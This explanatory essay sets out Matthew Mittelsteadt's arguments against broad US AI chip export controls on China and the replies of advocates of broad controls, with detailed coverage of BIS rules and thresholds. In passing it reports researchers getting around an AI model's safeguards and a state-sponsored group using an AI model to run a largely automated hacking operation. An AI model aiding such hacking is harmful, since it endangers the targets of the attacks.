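# Matthew Mittelsteadt's case for narrow rather than broad AI chip export controls

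## US chip export controls on China and Mittelsteadt's place in the debate

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Export controls forbid anyone to sell or send certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. Much of the dispute about these controls is over how broad they should be. Broad controls cover whole countries or classes of chips, regardless of buyer or use, while narrow controls cover only particular dangerous uses, particular buyers or a few items that are hard to replace.

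Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher with a background in cybersecurity and healthcare IT, is a critic of broad controls. At the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, he worked on the design of AI regulation, critical infrastructure and the supply of AI talent (Mercatus Center, *Matt Mittelsteadt*). In early 2025 he moved to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. His interests there included "preserving tech market access and international trade" (Cato Institute, *Matt Mittelsteadt*). He is now a senior researcher on the Frontier Security team at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS, *Matthew Mittelsteadt*). His longer papers are mostly about domestic US AI policy, and his remarks on chips are short and spread over several articles.

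### AI chips and compute

An AI chip is a processor, such as Nvidia's H100, built for the calculations that train and run AI models. A model is a very large collection of numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model's outputs improve. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and an AI chip does thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does a handful. Developers wire thousands of AI chips together in a data centre and may run them for months to train one model. They then need chips to run the finished model for users. The computing power available for both jobs is called compute. Other things equal, a developer with more compute can train a more capable model and serve more people.

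An AI chip's performance depends on the speed of its memory and its links to other chips as well as its processing speed, because a chip does no work while it waits for data. This is why the best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory packed close to the processor. Regulators have had to decide which of these quantities to measure, and they have changed the measures they use more than once.

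Chips are an attractive target for export controls because so few companies can make them or the equipment and components they depend on. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists Nvidia and AMD as leading suppliers of chips and the Dutch firm ASML as a leading supplier of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supplied the entire market for high-bandwidth memory in 2023. All of these companies are based in the United States or friendly countries.

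### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. It keeps a list of sensitive goods, and a company that wants to send a listed item to a covered country must apply for a licence. BIS also publishes how it will review applications. Under a "presumption of denial", it refuses unless the applicant can show good reason for an exception, while "case-by-case review" leaves officials free to approve. BIS can open or close a market by switching between the two, without changing the list.

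Other powers depend on the buyer or the use. BIS can put a foreign company on its Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to sell it US goods. It can also forbid particular end uses. Catch-all controls are one example. They let the government stop the export of any good, even one not on a control list, that would aid a forbidden use such as making nuclear or biological weapons. These controls are older than the AI chip rules, and Mittelsteadt's alternative relies on them.

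Most of Nvidia's advanced chips are made in Taiwan, so a rule confined to goods shipped from the United States would miss them. The foreign direct product rule covers them by extending US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Since advanced chip factories everywhere use some American tools, the rule reaches almost any advanced AI chip, whoever designed it.

### The rules of 2022 and 2023, and a worked example

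The first rule of the series, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered AI chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) later restated its concern that China wanted the chips for AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. But the control was broad, applying to civilian buyers in China as well as the armed forces.

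The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded both a limit on computing performance and a limit of 600 gigabytes per second on the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia kept the performance but slowed the links, to 400 gigabytes per second in the A800 and 300 in the H800 according to CSIS, and could legally sell both chips in China. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

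In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and made the performance score decisive. The score is called total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to handle, and a typical AI chip does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Multiplying operations per second by bit length therefore gives the chip the same score either way. According to Mondaq's summary, the rule's upper band covers any chip that scores 4,800 or more, as well as chips that score at least 1,600 and have a "performance density" of 5.92 or more. Performance density is roughly the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the density test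 exists because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips, each below the limit, into the equivalent of one large chip above it.

The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Nvidia's specifications. Multiplying that by 8 gives a score of about 15,800, more than three times the limit. The H800 had the same arithmetic speed, so it also exceeded the limit.

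Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of 2,368. That is below the rule's upper band. According to Export Compliance Daily, the lower band begins at a score of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20's score was 32 points below the first threshold. It also fell outside the second because its density was only 2.9, as the chip is large for its speed, at about 814 square millimetres. Nvidia could therefore sell it in China without a licence. Neither threshold depended on memory, and the H20's memory was at least as fast as the H100's, so the chip was good for running finished models but poor for training them.

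In the 2023 revision, BIS also extended the restrictions to 43 more countries, by CSIS's count, to stop resale to China. It began requiring a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips would go to a third country. BIS restated this requirement in guidance of 31 May 2026, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

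### December 2024 and the AI Diffusion Rule

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment, and extended the foreign direct product rule to equipment made outside the United States. According to CSIS, the bureau also added 140 more companies to the Entity List at the same time. These listings were narrow in form because they named individual companies, but they served a policy aimed at a whole industry.

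In its final days, the Biden administration issued the broadest chip export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners would have had nearly free access. China and other countries under US arms embargoes would have stayed shut out. The middle tier, which included most of the world, would have faced caps on the compute it could import. The rule also covered the weights (the numbers that training produces) of the most advanced closed models.

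Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis in *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). BIS now said that the rule would have stifled American innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status", according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risk. The older controls on China stayed in place.

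### Reversals on the H20 and the H200

Policy on chip sales to China itself changed repeatedly during 2025. In April the administration told Nvidia that it would now need a licence to sell the H20 there, which halted sales. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such chips in China. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%.

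A BIS rule effective 15 January 2026 put the H200 decision into regulation. It moved chips of this class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The change covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to the Compute Law Blog. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so its total processing performance is also about 15,800. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation falls outside these limits.

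To get a licence, an exporter must have an independent US laboratory test every shipment and must show that American customers will not go short. The combined performance of the chips it sends to China may not exceed half that of the chips it ships to US customers for use in the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Buyers must also screen their own customers so that no military user can rent the chips remotely. The licence requirement still covers every buyer in China, but approval now depends partly on the buyer and the intended use, which are the criteria a narrow control would use.

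### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Controls on shipping chips do not by themselves stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips over the internet in another country, such as Malaysia, which is known as remote access. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* reports that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a Remote Access Security Act to address this. However, the measure now in force is a regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026.

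Under it, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance of 12,000,000, at one site or across linked sites. That is about 760 H100-equivalents, meaning any mix of chips with the same total score as 760 H100s. Developers of leading models use many thousands, so the rule also covers much smaller clusters than theirs.

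The duty also applies to data centres that change customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products or posts for users of shops and social media, because BIS does not see the same threat in them.

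The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. The same document formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after the announcement. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still amend the text.

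### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Nearly all the controls so far have been regulations, which an administration can suspend with a press release, as it did in May 2025. Three bills would write parts of the policy into law. In July 2026 their supporters moved to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

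The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, so licensed H200 sales would remain possible unless Congress blocked them. The bill also includes language on remote access. These details come from Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting.

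The MATCH Act would restrict the chipmaking equipment that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may sell to China, and would give partner governments 150 days to align their own controls. Faisal writes that an earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but negotiators softened this to a requirement for US permission.

To curb smuggling, the Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require either regular inventories or some form of location verification, which checks that an exported chip is still where its buyer said it would be. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among software, hardware and physical methods, including periodic on-site audits (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The final wording may differ.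 As of 4 December, Bloomberg expected congressional leaders to release the full defence package within days.

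## Mittelsteadt's argument against broad controls and his alternative

Mittelsteadt's objection to broad controls starts from the view that the countries that pull ahead are the ones that spread a technology most effectively through their firms, schools and government offices, even if someone else invented it. He and Jordan Schneider, the founder of the ChinaTalk podcast and newsletter, argued this in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema. They call the spread of a technology "diffusion".

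They take much of their history from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the United States in chemical invention, but the United States trained more chemical engineers, who applied European breakthroughs across many industries. Electricity took more than five decades to significantly change manufacturing productivity because factories needed new layouts and workers needed new skills. If AI follows the same course, a better model will be worth little until ordinary firms use it.

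All of these cases concern adoption at home, and none involves a government that tried to withhold an essential input from a rival, so they don't show whether that would work. Diffusion also needs chips, because every new user adds to the demand for compute.

In the other half of the essay, Schneider and Mittelsteadt argue that an American lead will not last. They expect Chinese firms to catch up in software by hiring researchers, stealing models and using open-source work, and they call the chip restrictions "quite porous". Nvidia had designed a chip to fit under the limits and had taken $5 billion in Chinese orders for it that year. Smugglers could move banned chips easily, and Chinese companies could rent the best chips through cloud providers abroad.

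They also concede that a Chinese firm might find it difficult to smuggle in enough chips to end its shortage, and that a lack of compute was holding large Chinese firms back. They predict that China was "perhaps a year or two off" from making chips roughly competitive with Nvidia's, but only "absent tighter export controls". Schneider had first made this forecast a week earlier, as he notes in ChinaTalk's *How Diffusion Will Win The AI Race*, but both men signed the essay, which implies that tighter controls might slow China down. It recommends no longer relying on the chip lead, but does not call for an end to the controls.

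### The argument, step by step

Mittelsteadt took a harder line in September 2024, in an article he co-wrote for the national security website Just Security, *Competition, Not Control, is Key to Winning the Global AI Race*. Combined with his remarks from 2025, it gives the following argument:

1. Smugglers bring controlled chips into China.
2. Chip companies redesign their products to fit under the legal limits and go on selling to China.
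3. China responds to the controls by investing in its own chip industry, with the aim of self-sufficiency.
4. US companies lose foreign markets, and with them the revenue that pays for research, while other countries come to rely less on US technology.
5. Broad controls therefore cost the United States more than they gain.

The claim about redesign has the best support. Mittelsteadt names the company and, in the Noema essay, gives a sum of money, and the A800, H800 and H20 all fit the pattern. It is less clear that the claim counts against broad controls. BIS restricted the A800 and H800 a year later by changing its test, so a critic could conclude that the limits were badly drawn and should be redrawn, rather than that they cover too many buyers.

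He offers much less on smuggling. The Just Security article describes "successful smuggling efforts, pouring controlled chips into the PRC", and the Noema essay calls smuggling "a relatively trivial task", but neither estimates how many chips got through. The number matters because several hundred thousand smuggled chips would defeat much of the purpose of the controls, while a few thousand would only embarrass BIS.

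The article presents the increase in Chinese investment as a response to the controls, but gives no figure for it and no estimate of what Beijing would have spent anyway. The Noema essay mentions "sustained and generous state support" for Chinese firms in other industries that require precision manufacturing, so some of the spending on chips might have come without the controls.

Mittelsteadt gave his fullest account of the cost to US firms in the spring of 2025, in an interview for Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes*. Closing off trade, he said, closes off the markets that earn revenue on American inventions. Without that revenue companies cannot invest in research and development, and without the research "we're going to start falling behind". This is a plausible mechanism, but he put no numbers on it: how much revenue the companies would lose, how much of it they would have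 spent on research, or whether demand elsewhere would make up the difference. (The same article in Reason cites the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as proof that the chip ban failed. That argument is the magazine's and not his.)

He is much more exact about tariffs. In March 2025 he sent the White House his *Comments of Matt Mittelsteadt in response to Request for Information* on its planned AI strategy, and half of the document argues against tariffs. He cites research that the 2018 and 2019 tariffs on Chinese goods raised semiconductor prices by 3–4% and cost the technology sector $32 billion. He also notes that US factories make only 20% of the country's power transformers, which data centres need, and that buyers were waiting 120 to 210 weeks for them. The comments give no comparable figures for export controls and do not discuss US chip export controls, although the AI Diffusion Rule was due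 to apply two months later.

There is also some tension between the steps. Nvidia still earns revenue from chips that are smuggled and from chips it redesigns to get around the controls. So the more the controls leak, the less revenue they cost American companies, and the less reason Chinese buyers have to switch to Chinese suppliers. Mittelsteadt can still be right on both counts if the controls leak enough to fail while blocking enough sales to hurt American companies, but he does not say how much they leak or how many sales they block.

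His conclusion also depends on how much the controls achieve. The Just Security article says that current policy carries risks "for little long-term strategic benefit", and the Noema essay supports this by arguing that any lead will be temporary. Neither estimates how much the controls have slowed China or what a temporary lead might be worth.

### Chips and models

Most of the Just Security article is about software. The Biden administration was reportedly considering export controls on closed models, which their developers do not publish, and a bill called the Enforce Act would have clarified and extended export rules for AI software and related services. The article objects that software crosses borders invisibly and that officials without access to the source code may be unable to tell a controlled AI system from any other program. It also argues that a ban on exporting closed models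 would withhold little, because open models, which anyone can download, already performed almost as well.

These arguments are stronger than the ones about chips, but they do not apply to AI chips, which are physical objects that only a few factories can make. The article contrasts software with physical goods and says only that controlling physical goods is "already difficult".

Mittelsteadt also discussed models in a November 2024 opinion piece in The Hill, *What is and isn't concerning about China's AI surprise*. Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's openly available Llama models for intelligence analysis and electronic warfare, and members of Congress called for restrictions on AI exports. Mittelsteadt answered that the models were obsolete. They placed 98th and 155th in a public ranking of chatbots, and he compared the worry to alarm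 that the Chinese army might find a use for Windows XP. He also suspected that the researchers' studies might be exaggerated or fabricated to provoke a bad decision in Washington.

He then used the episode to argue for openness. He wrote that the worldwide adoption of Windows, Android and iOS had given Silicon Valley the revenue and data to develop today's AI, and that Chinese use of Llama suggested American AI was becoming a global default in the same way. He worried instead about how seriously China was applying the technology. He concluded that the "application of AI is the real AI race", citing a survey in which Chinese businesses were 18% ahead of American ones in using generative AI.

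Two of Mittelsteadt's claims are in tension. He dismisses the Llama studies on the grounds that old technology gives an army no strategic edge over the United States, but he also says that the winner of a conflict will be whoever makes best use of the technology it has, not necessarily whoever has the best technology. If old models are harmless because they are old, keeping a rival's models old has some value, and that is one purpose of the chip controls. He would reply that China will get "functional AI tech" whatever Washington does, but this is a prediction, and "functional" is a low standard.

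In the same month he published a post called "Trump's AI Choice: Compete or Control?" in *Digital Spirits*, a newsletter he and Susannah Petitt contribute to. Its subtitle describes "excessive tariffs and export controls" as a critical risk to America's AI edge. In the rest of his work, he also treats export controls as one of several barriers to trade.

His clearest statement on a chip rule came in 2025, after reports that President Trump would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. In a comment published by the Cato Institute, Mittelsteadt called the rule an "immensely complicated bureaucratic mess" and its partial removal "the right call". He also asked whether the rule's limits on exporting the weights of advanced models would go, saying they would burden exporters with licences and expensive data-centre security. He had already told Reason that no existing model exceeded the rule's threshold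 for training computation, and that heavy training "in and of itself does not make [AI] intelligent or risky".

The administration dropped the whole rule, but the worry turned out to be reasonable. On 12 June 2026, BIS ordered the US company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was the first US export control on an AI model, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026). The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable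 5, Mythos 5* (MLex, 2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June (*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Cyber Security News, 2026).

Other writers drew lessons consistent with Mittelsteadt's argument. Cameron Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, wrote that the order had "set fire" to the administration's plan to export American AI, because it gave allies a reason to build alternatives (Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*). Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model the next day and advertised it as free of borders. Z.ai cannot have built the model overnight, so the order can have affected only the release's timing and sales pitch. Neither article measures whether foreign customers left American models because of those 18 days, which is harder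 to establish.

### What he would do instead

The Just Security article recommends a "do no harm" and "common sense" approach to export controls on AI, using existing legal powers where possible. Mittelsteadt had used the same phrase in the Noema essay, where it meant finding and removing rules that hold AI back "for little societal gain". It is a loose test for export controls because it includes no measure of harm and no threshold. It works better as a presumption that officials should try existing powers before writing new rules.

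The article names two such powers: BIS's authority to restrict AI systems built for particular applications, and the catch-all control. Roughly, if someone found that an AI system could help make a nuclear or biological weapon, the government would use an existing power to stop that system's export. Systems without such a finding would stay on the market. The article describes this procedure only for AI systems. A catch-all control could legally stop a shipment of chips too, but a chip has no fixed purpose, so officials would need to know what the buyer meant to do with it.

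Mittelsteadt set out a similar approach to imports in more detail in a 2025 Cato Institute essay on DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a ban on all Chinese AI, and OpenAI wanted to ban Chinese models that created privacy and security risks. Mittelsteadt preferred to let most users choose, with app stores removing unsafe software, and to keep legal bans for "bounded, security-critical contexts", such as a bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices. (The "catch-all ban" he opposes in this essay is a sweeping measure, unlike the catch-all controls he favours elsewhere, which apply only to forbidden uses.) However, the final user of a chip shipped to Malaysia may be harder to identify than a US government device.

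Existing powers can also be broad. In 2025 the think tank IFP argued that sales of Nvidia's H20 to China already broke a restriction on supplying chips for supercomputers, and Nvidia soon disclosed that the government had told it the same. A rule about one end use was enough to stop sales of a whole product line. Similarly, BIS issued the Anthropic order in response to a specific weakness in particular models, but cut off every foreigner, whatever they used the models for. How much trade a power blocks depends on how officials define the forbidden use or user, so relying on older powers, as Mittelsteadt prefers, does not guarantee narrow controls.

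The rest of his programme is about spreading American AI. The Just Security article calls for the United States to lead in writing international technical standards, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and to fund AI systems suited to less widely supported languages and to local customs. Its reason is that most future users will live outside the United States. In July 2025, he told the Cato Institute that America's AI success "depends on foreign market access" and warned that foreign customers would not want models shaped by the US government's political preferences.

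For domestic policy, the Noema essay proposes mapping every law that affects AI so that Congress can find overlaps and needless barriers. It supports a Food and Drug Administration proposal to approve the organisations that make medical software instead of reviewing each product, which would let them update AI systems quickly. It opposes licensing for AI and calls for schools and government offices to adopt the technology sooner. Schneider and Mittelsteadt do favour some intervention: public investment in AI safety, more openness about training data, and possibly limits on AI-generated content in political advertising. This is partly because they fear that a public backlash would slow adoption more than modest rules would.

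Almost all of this is compatible with strict chip controls on China. The government could map its regulations, reform medical approvals and keep H100s out of China at the same time. Chip controls conflict with spreading American AI mainly in third countries, where a cap on chip imports directly limits that spread. Mittelsteadt's case is therefore strongest against the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped imports for most of the world. It is weaker against controls aimed only at China, unless one also thinks that Chinese dependence on American chips is desirable. He comes close to this view in The Hill, where he counts Chinese use of Llama as a sign of American strength, but he does not apply it to chips.

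He did not think scrapping the rule had solved the problem. In May 2025 he told Reason, in *What To Expect Now That Trump Has Scrapped Biden's Crippling AI Regulations*, that the administration seemed to want to negotiate controls with each country separately. He said this might produce "195 country-specific flavors of AI export controls", which would make American companies less competitive and overwhelm the officials who process licences. He therefore objects to complexity as well as breadth, and narrow controls can also be complex. Unlike the system he feared, the remote-access rule of November 2026 set a single worldwide threshold, with extra licence requirements for five named countries.

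### What he leaves open

Mittelsteadt does not name a chip he would still keep from China in the Noema essay, the Just Security article or his Cato statements. He might allow everything up to Nvidia's latest generation, or he might accept a ban on the most powerful chips and object only to the limits on weaker ones and on friendly countries. His general principles fit both of these very different policies. It is also unclear from these texts whether he would keep the controls on chipmaking equipment. In 2023 he and Schneider described remote access as a gap in the controls without saying whether the government should close it.

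He also does not say how much evidence a catch-all control should require. If officials must show that a particular buyer intends to build a weapon, they will rarely be able to act in time. If they need only show that a chip could help someone build one, the control becomes broad again because it covers every advanced AI chip.

All of these statements date from 2023 to 2025, before the government moved to allow H200 sales in China and before the remote-access rule. Mittelsteadt's biography at IAPS doesn't include a view on chip controls, and his move there is not evidence that he has changed his mind. The most recent issues of his newsletter listed by Reletter are about cybersecurity, including one on a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude to run an almost fully automated hacking operation.

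## Why advocates defend broad controls and doubt narrower ones

Mittelsteadt expects any American lead in AI to be temporary and cares more about how widely a country uses the technology than about that lead. Advocates of broad controls think that the lead in chips can last for years and that a country short of chips cannot use AI widely either. They have published replies to arguments like his, but those replies do not name him.

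### Compute as the input to withhold

David Feith (2026), a Hudson Institute fellow and former National Security Council official, made the case for broad controls to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026. He granted that China has world-class engineers, enormous energy resources and a government willing to back strategic technologies. But he argued that compute will probably decide the contest, and that the United States and its allies are well ahead in compute. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), goes further in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, writing that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. If he is right, chips are the only input Washington can usefully withhold.

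McGuire compares the two countries by the total computing power of the chips they produce, which is each chip's performance multiplied by the number made. A country with weaker chips could in principle compensate by making more. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, he assumed that Chinese engineers could link weaker chips together without losing any performance. He still concluded that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could not make enough chips to catch Nvidia, because Chinese factories cannot buy the best chipmaking equipment.

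A shortage of compute limits how many large models a country can train. McGuire estimates that the compute used in a leading training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, so a supply that grows more slowly supports fewer such runs each year. The shortage also limits research. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim compare building a model to a chemical experiment in which researchers try many mixtures and discard the failures. A developer with more chips can run more of these trials. Finally, the shortage limits how many users a developer can serve, especially with models that reason at length before answering.

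The point about users is the advocates' best answer to Mittelsteadt because it starts from his premise that the country that spreads AI most widely wins. A chip shortage slows China in that contest. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) likewise argues that Chinese companies that depend on stockpiled chips and foreign cloud providers will struggle to spread their models through the economy.

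Feith and McGuire also use the argument about foreign markets against chip sales to China. Feith would count worldwide American sales of cloud services, models and applications, as well as chip sales in China. A chip sold to Alibaba earns money for Nvidia, but it may also help Alibaba take customers from American cloud companies in other countries. McGuire estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would have given it more compute than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029, and enough to build data centres abroad. His forecast assumed sales on a scale that never happened, and he found no large Chinese-owned AI data centre outside China at the time.

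McGuire told ChinaTalk that AI could help a military erode the American advantage in logistics, find ways through cyber defences and coordinate swarms of drones. Thousands of drones constantly querying a model would need a great deal of compute, so a chip shortage could affect military operations as well as AI research. He gave no examples of China using AI in these ways.

Advocates also dispute that the controls caused China's drive for self-sufficiency. Martijn Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, point out that Beijing had set targets for domestic chip production in 2015 and fallen well short of them. Feith adds that China became dominant or self-sufficient in solar panels, batteries, high-speed rail and other goods that the United States had never comparably controlled. This history is good evidence that Beijing would have pursued its own chips anyway,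 but it does not show that the controls left the pace unchanged. Rasser and Wolf, who supported the controls, had "little doubt" that they would strengthen China's drive.

Feith says that loosening the controls would "subsidize" Chinese self-sufficiency. That is plausible for chipmaking equipment, which Chinese factories would use to make more chips. It is less obvious for finished chips, because Nvidia would compete with Huawei for the same customers. McGuire answers that Beijing can guarantee buyers for every chip Huawei makes and let Nvidia supply the rest, which works as long as China needs more chips than it can produce. Some critics also treat equipment and finished chips differently. According to ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson would tighten the controls on equipment and drop those on finished chips.

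### The dispute over DeepSeek

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4, for $5.6 million. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model competitive with OpenAI's o1. Critics took this as proof that the export controls had failed.

Advocates base part of their reply on when DeepSeek could legally buy its chips. RAND notes that DeepSeek had acquired a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the controls began, and that it said it trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. DeepSeek therefore succeeded with chips that the controls had not blocked. This supports Mittelsteadt's complaint about redesigned chips, but it is little evidence of what a tighter limit would have done.

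Lin and Heim also deny that the low cost was a break with the past. Over twelve years, they write, better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given result roughly every eight months. Those 18 halvings reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 262,000. American companies can apply the same savings to far more chips. Lin and Heim also argue that if scarcity produced better research, startups with little compute would lead the field.

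DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." He would gain from an end to the ban, but only because the chips are valuable, so his complaint still supports the case for broad controls. It does not show how far the shortage set DeepSeek back.

The Foundation for American Innovation argued in January 2025 that the controls had not yet had time to "fully bite". New chips take two to three years to develop and ship, so it expected the gap between the US and China to widen as Chinese stockpiles aged. This was a fair point fifteen months after BIS closed the H800 loophole. By December 2026, more than three years had passed since that change, so advocates can no longer use the delay to explain a weak effect.

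### Why a rule about use is hard to enforce

Rasser and Wolf explain that before 2022, the older powers Mittelsteadt favours already barred exports to China of chips designed or modified for weapons, and of anything the government knew was meant for making weapons or other military goods. The 2022 rule extended controls to ordinary commercial chips sold to buyers with no known military purpose.

Advocates think the older powers miss such sales. Suppose a Chinese cloud company orders chips for an online shopping service. Its declaration to the exporter may be true, but a year later it rents computing time to a military institute, or sells the chips to one. The company is unlikely to refuse the institute, because China's policy of military-civil fusion directs commercial technology towards military modernisation. BIS has no authority in China, so its staff would need Beijing's consent to visit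 the data centre. If they got in, they would find the same servers whether the last job was a product search or a missile simulation. A catch-all control depends on knowing how the chips are used, and in this case the exporter and BIS would find out late or not at all.

Under a ban on all sales to China, the exporter and BIS need to know only where the chip is going and who owns the buyer. McGuire therefore calls countrywide controls the "most important and robust" kind and expects controls on named companies to remain a game of "whack-a-mole".

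Catch-all powers can cover more than goods. In 2022 BIS used one to stop Americans from servicing advanced chip factories in China, reasoning that such help amounted to supporting weapons of mass destruction. Rasser and Wolf doubted that allies would read their own powers so broadly. They also noted that no US or allied control at the time stopped a Chinese customer from renting advanced computing abroad, unless the provider knew that the work was for weapons of mass destruction. The remote-access rule of November 2026 narrows that gap with a test based on where the customer is headquartered, which is much easier to establish than what the customer is computing.

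The Entity List avoids some of these problems because officials judge a buyer once instead of tracking each use. But a listed company can buy through a subsidiary that is not on the list. In 2025 BIS extended its restrictions automatically to majority-owned subsidiaries, and Feith says the administration shelved the change after Beijing threatened retaliation. Listing can also be slow. US agencies had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer, since 2024, according to a CNBC headline listed by CFR. The government listed it on 23 November 2026, according to Eric Revell's *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026). BIS cited a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other companies would divert chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Megaspeed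 denies wrongdoing.

The licences for H200-class chips tested whether officials could judge buyers one by one. BIS approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested for Chinese companies, according to House committee records released in November 2026 and reported in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Of the approved chips, 272,000, or 31%, were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which are all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Every application listed the risk of diversion as "low". The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said the applications named two fake companies, which he suspected of smuggling.

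The records are less damning than they look. Some buyers joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had approved their licences. The analyst Stacy Rasgon pointed out that BIS had approved only about one chip in four, and Nvidia said the review took more than half a year and imposed strict conditions. Despite these approvals, the head of BIS told Congress in July that exports of H200s had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The case is also an imperfect test of Mittelsteadt's proposal, since the licence requirement still covered every Chinese buyer. But if officials struggle to vet buyers who must apply and supply documents, they will find it harder to police buyers who need not apply.

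Advocates have a weaker case outside China. Feith himself describes "massive" smuggling, all of it under broad controls. His main example is the indictment of a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. A destination is easier to check than a use, but only until someone reships the goods. BIS then has to find out who really controls a company in Malaysia, whether the controls are broad or narrow.

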